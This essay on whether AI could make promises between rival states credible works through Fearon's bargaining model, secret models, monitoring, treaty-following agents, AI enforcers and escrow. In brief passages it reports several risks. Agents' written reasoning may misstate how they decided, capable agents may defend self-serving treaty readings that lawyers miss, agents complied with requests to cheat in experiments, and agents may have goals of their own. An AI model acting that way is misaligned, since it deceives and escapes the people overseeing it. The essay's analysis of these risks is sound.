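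An attack would also have to work. In Fearon's model, war settles the dispute for good, but sabotage might only delay the power shift, and the attacker would then have to sabotage the rival again. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also sees no obvious point at which a rival's progress would justify an attack. Delaney replies that a threat can deter without a precise threshold, and that the computing power for advanced AI is currently concentrated in places that are fairly easy to damage.

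The strongest reason for either country to hold back from war is that both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either one going to war over an activity that looks harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a state might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was improving explosively.

Governments can reduce what a rival would gain from sabotage by dispersing or hardening their data centres. For this reason, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient. However, a rival might decide to attack before the protection is complete.

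### What unreleased models add

Analysts can use satellite images to estimate the capacity of a data centre, but the images do not show which models it runs or what those models can do. Outsiders can test a model after its developer releases it, but if the developer keeps its strongest model for internal use, foreign governments must rely on spies, leaks and guesswork.

The possibility of a secret AI model adds an information failure to the commitment problem. Suppose that, in the worked example, B does not know whether A has a secret model that will raise A's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.7. If there is no such model, the 30/70 split lasts and is worth 7 to B. If there is one, B gets 0.7 in the first period and later shares worth 1.8, for a total of 2.5. War is worth 6 to B. B will therefore attack if it thinks there is more than about a 22 percent chance that the model exists, even if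 A does not have one. A would deny having the model in either case, so a denial would not reassure B.

Reliable information would prevent the war if A had no secret model, but would remove B's last reason to wait if A did have one. A might also refuse an inspection that could show whether it has one, because inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets.

In a volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of uncertainty before AGI is more dangerous than AGI itself, and that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage argues in the same volume that the speed of the race is dangerous because it encourages companies and countries to neglect safety and security. Kreps's proposal also depends on rivals choosing to be transparent, and a faster race could make the shift in power more sudden.

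Uncertainty may sometimes help keep the peace. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that rivals who suspect the United States of seeking dominance would be easier to reassure than rivals who were sure of it.

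## Could AI make promises between states credible?

People who are hopeful about AI and peace reply that it could make states' promises credible as well as provide information. Fearon's gunslingers could have kept their truce if the town had had a sheriff. AI might help states create an enforcer like that, or make promises they cannot break. Either would change the rules of the game, though in his 2020 talk Fearon thought it was less clear that AI could do this.

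### Catching a cheat early enough

Monitoring is the most modest way AI could make promises between states more credible. It supplies only information, but about what a state is doing rather than how strong or determined it is. This can ease a commitment problem if the other side learns of a breach in time to punish it.

The worked example gives an idea of how early monitoring has to detect a build-up. Suppose A can choose whether to build up its forces, and promises not to in return for the 30/70 split. Keeping the promise is worth 3 to A. If A breaks it, B attacks as soon as it finds out, because letting the build-up finish would leave B with at most 2.8. War is worth 10p − 1 to A, where p is A's chance of winning when B attacks. A therefore gains by cheating only if it can raise p above 0.4 before B notices. Monitoring that catches the build-up sooner keeps the peace without an outside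 enforcer, but if p has already reached 0.5, monitoring fails to deter A even if B learns exactly what A has done.

Advanced AI needs large data centres, which are hard to hide. Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, consider several ways to hide them, such as burying them or disguising them as heavy industry, but think many states would struggle, since a rival could look for unusual electricity use or rely on ordinary spying. However, outsiders cannot see what the models inside can do, so a breakthrough in a known data centre could take p well past 0.4 before a rival noticed.

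According to *Demonstrating Restraint*, rivals would need to be sure that the AI systems they know about are not dangerous to them and that there are no secret ones. Checking for secret systems might require tracking much of a country's computing power, and fear of exposing secrets has undercut arms control agreements before.

### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

Maas and Olasunkanmi propose building the promise into AI agents. These agents may come to do much of a state's work, including its logistics and intelligence analysis. A treaty-following agent would obey its government except where an instruction would breach a particular treaty. If A's armed forces depended on agents that refused to help A take more than 30 percent of the territory, B could expect the split to last.

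Before accepting a goal or taking an action, the agent would identify the parts of the treaty that the goal or action might breach. It would work out the plausible readings of those parts. If the text was unclear, it would consult other international law or the rulings of the treaty's own tribunal. It would then estimate how likely a breach was, and refuse if the risk was higher than the parties had agreed to accept. Such treaties could be far more detailed than today's, with separate rules for individual military bases or data centres.

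Ordinary AI agents might make promises between states less credible. Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders or leak them to the press, and some fear prosecution. An agent loyal only to its government would face fewer of these restraints. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which machine agents complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did. After a breach, a rival might also be unable to tell whether the government ordered it or the agent acted on its own.

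The rival would still need proof that the agents work as described. An agent's written reasoning is weak evidence because it may not reflect how the agent reached its decision. An agent might also favour interpretations that suit its own government, and a very capable one could defend a bad interpretation so well that human lawyers miss the flaw. Such checks may also get harder as AI advances. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, draws on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate.

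Inspectors could compare the model a state is running with a version both sides had approved. They could also require agents to connect to a certified server that audits a random sample of their decisions. But these checks would cover only the agents inspectors knew about. A state could give the forbidden job to another department, a supposedly private company, a hidden data centre or human soldiers.

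New generations of models raise the same difficulty. A treaty could require AI agents that do AI research to make every successor treaty-following too. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that this might require more authority than most states would give to AI, and that it would be dangerous if the agents had goals of their own.

A state might not need to cheat, because many treaties allow withdrawal and an agent that follows a treaty would also follow its exit clause. In the worked example, A could wait until the second period, withdraw lawfully and demand 80 percent. A treaty with no exit would prevent this, but fewer governments would sign it. Treaty-following agents therefore seem better suited to stopping unauthorised or opportunistic breaches than to holding back a state that has become much stronger and wants a new deal.

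### An enforcer that both sides trust

A more radical idea is for rivals to hand control of their weapons to an AI system they both trust. This would be the nearest thing to Fearon's sheriff. States have occasionally created an enforcer above themselves, as the American states did when they gave military power to a federal government. But rival great powers have never found an institution they would trust this much. Supporters think they could trust an AI system, because it might come with strong guarantees that it would follow a fixed set of rules indefinitely.

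Proponents of an AI enforcer accept that verification would be difficult. Inspecting a model's weights does not show how it will behave, one side might sabotage the model during training, and any tool for checking it would itself need checking. They argue that rivals need enough confidence rather than certainty, and that very capable AI systems could help provide that confidence by jointly training the enforcer or by inspecting each other.

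The worked example shows how confident B must be that the enforcer is honest. Suppose B gives up its weapons and will get nothing if A secretly controls the enforcer. If the enforcer is honest, the 30/70 split is worth 7 to B, while war is worth 6. B should accept the deal if it thinks the chance of betrayal is below one in seven, or about 14 percent. If war cost B only 0.1 instead of 1, that limit would fall to about 1.4 percent.

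States that fear a nuclear war might therefore settle for a fairly imperfect enforcer. However, they would have no track record for estimating the risk, and their leaders may consider conquest far worse than losing a disputed territory.

*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on bargaining between advanced AI systems, describes a less drastic option in which the parties together build an arbitrator that only judges whether their commitments are sincere. If the parties had similar abilities, each could be fairly confident that nobody had secretly biased it. But the arbitrator would have to be far more capable than the systems it judged, and it is unclear by how much. Humans have much larger brains than salamanders, yet nobody can predict what a salamander will do next from a snapshot of its brain. The arbitrator might also take more resources to run than the parties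 gained from it.

Even a reliable enforcer would be useless if leaders refused to hand over their weapons. Supporters expect this reluctance to fade as AI takes over more military and economic work. Leaders would already depend on AI systems, which would negotiate the deal and explain why it was better than war or falling hopelessly behind. Small agreements could come first and grow into larger ones. This seems too optimistic, because a leader who trusts an AI system to run supply lines can still switch it off, while an enforcer is useful only if no leader can switch it off.

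The same supporters concede that faster change usually makes commitment problems worse. They add that it raises the stakes, which puts more pressure on states to negotiate. But higher stakes also make misplaced trust more dangerous, so it is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

An enforcer that worked could be dangerous for a different reason. It would make promises credible by making them impossible to undo, which would also make their mistakes hard to correct. The settlement would favour whoever held power when the rivals agreed to it, and later generations might have no way to change it. If the AI systems were loyal to leaders rather than to their countries, the leaders of the major powers could permanently seize everyone else's share.

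### A promise from the leading state

Treaties and joint enforcers need rivals to agree. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask what the United States could do alone to convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage.

They identify two difficulties. The power-shift problem is that the promise has to hold in a future where the United States is far stronger and richer, so a penalty that looks large today might seem trivial by then. The type-shift problem is that intentions change. Leaders who are sincere now may lose office, or become more aggressive once domination is within reach. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival that expects restraint from today's leaders holds back only if

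chance of a change in intentions ≤ cost of war ÷ loss from domination

If domination would be ten times as bad for the rival as war, it attacks when it puts that chance above 10 percent.

Spending money would not prove a government's good intentions, because an aggressive government would spend just as readily. It has even more to gain from avoiding an attack until it is ready to dominate. A public promise is better in principle because breaking it damages a state's reputation, but the promise is credible only if that damage outweighs the gains from domination. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries by then would have lost much of their power to do so.

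Escrow would create a more concrete penalty. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival. The United States might try to retake them by force, but it would have to strike the host and the rival at once. Patell and Guest doubt that a politically acceptable deposit would be large enough to restrain an aggressive government.

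Automatic degradation would not need the host. For example, sensors that detected an American first strike would trigger a switch that cut the power to important military data centres. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a similar structure. If a party complained of a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A switch on military systems would be riskier, because an adversary could fake evidence of a strike to disable them. The United States could also build new systems without the switch.

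Foreclosure guarantees are meant to make domination impossible rather than unattractive. The United States might build missiles that shut down on entering a rival's airspace, or AI systems that cannot design decisive weapons. These guarantees share the weaknesses of treaty-following agents, since a rival would have to verify them and make sure that the restricted systems were not replaced with unrestricted ones. They might also have to restrict useful science, because an AI system that refuses to design weapons can still make discoveries that people turn into weapons.

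Patell and Guest think that even these measures would probably not fully reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it. But a real rival may not know whether such an advantage is possible, or whether the United States will get it or would want to use it for domination.

Suppose a rival gives each of these a 50 percent chance, assuming the ones before it hold. The chance of domination is then 12.5 percent, slightly above the 10 percent at which the rival would attack. Any signal that lowered its estimate of American aggression from 50 to below 40 percent would prevent war. Several modest measures together might achieve this, such as giving Congress more control over first strikes. The promise might also only need to last until the rival caught up.

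This advantage could disappear as AI improves. If the rival became certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage, the chance of aggression would have to fall to 10 percent. Some signals could even hasten this, because new rules for AI-designed weapons might lead the rival to think that such weapons were close.

### What AI agents could promise each other

Some game theorists have studied what would be possible if AI agents could read each other's code. In a simple case, two sides each submit a program to play a single game in which each side would normally do better by cheating. Each program cooperates if the other is an exact copy of itself and cheats otherwise. Neither side can gain by submitting a different program, so both cooperate. They don't need an enforcer because each side's promise binds it only if the other has made the same promise.

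*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extended this idea to secrets. In one of its examples, a country could avoid a war by letting inspectors see how strong its army is. But the inspectors would also find a weak point that the opponent could attack, so the country keeps them out and the two sides fight. Japan had a similar reason for secrecy in 1904. An AI agent could reveal the country's strength only to an agent that had already bound itself not to exploit the weak point.

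DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that agents with this ability can reach any efficient outcome, as long as each party gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to punish it. Fey and Ramsay's finding that some secrets make a risk of war unavoidable does not apply to these agents, because they can prove what they reveal and cannot back out of the deal. In principle, the same technology could therefore solve both information failures and commitment problems.

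To meet the proof's ideal conditions, an agent would have to show that the code it shares really controls its behaviour, without that code revealing its secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of the agents in a secure digital box, where they could inspect each other's code. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to pass on information an agent had refused to disclose. Even then, agents trained separately by different countries might not understand each other's commitments.

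Credible commitments can also cause conflict. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two agents dividing a resource. One might commit to taking at least 50 percent and the other to taking 70 percent, each hoping that the other will give way. If neither does, the bargaining fails even though both commitments are credible. Agents can reduce this danger by making their demands depend on each other's commitments. However, one or both agents might refuse to learn about the other's commitments in order to show that they cannot be pressured.

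### Will the tools be ready in time?

States have to trust a commitment tool before the power shift it is meant to manage. In the worked example, B must choose between peace and war in the first period. If a reliable enforcer appeared only in the second period, A could already demand 80 percent and would have no reason to accept an enforcer that held it to 30. B can foresee this, so the hope of a future enforcer would not stop it from attacking.

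*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests that early AI systems could be superhuman in other ways but poor at making credible commitments, because their workings would be too hard to understand. Later systems might be more transparent. Chips able to enforce limits on AI might also take time to develop, several years by one estimate that Patell and Guest cite.

An AI system capable enough to guarantee a settlement might also be able to upset the balance of power. The state that built it first would then have the least reason to share control of it. Supporters of a jointly controlled enforcer reply that it might not need superhuman intelligence, since a very large number of trustworthy human-level systems could be enough.

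States can take simpler measures, such as monitoring data centres or placing chips in escrow, without waiting for an AI enforcer. They could also agree to slow AI development, which would make the power shift more gradual and leave more time to test other tools. But a promise to slow down creates its own commitment problem, so rivals would need a way to detect cheating before it gave the cheater an advantage.
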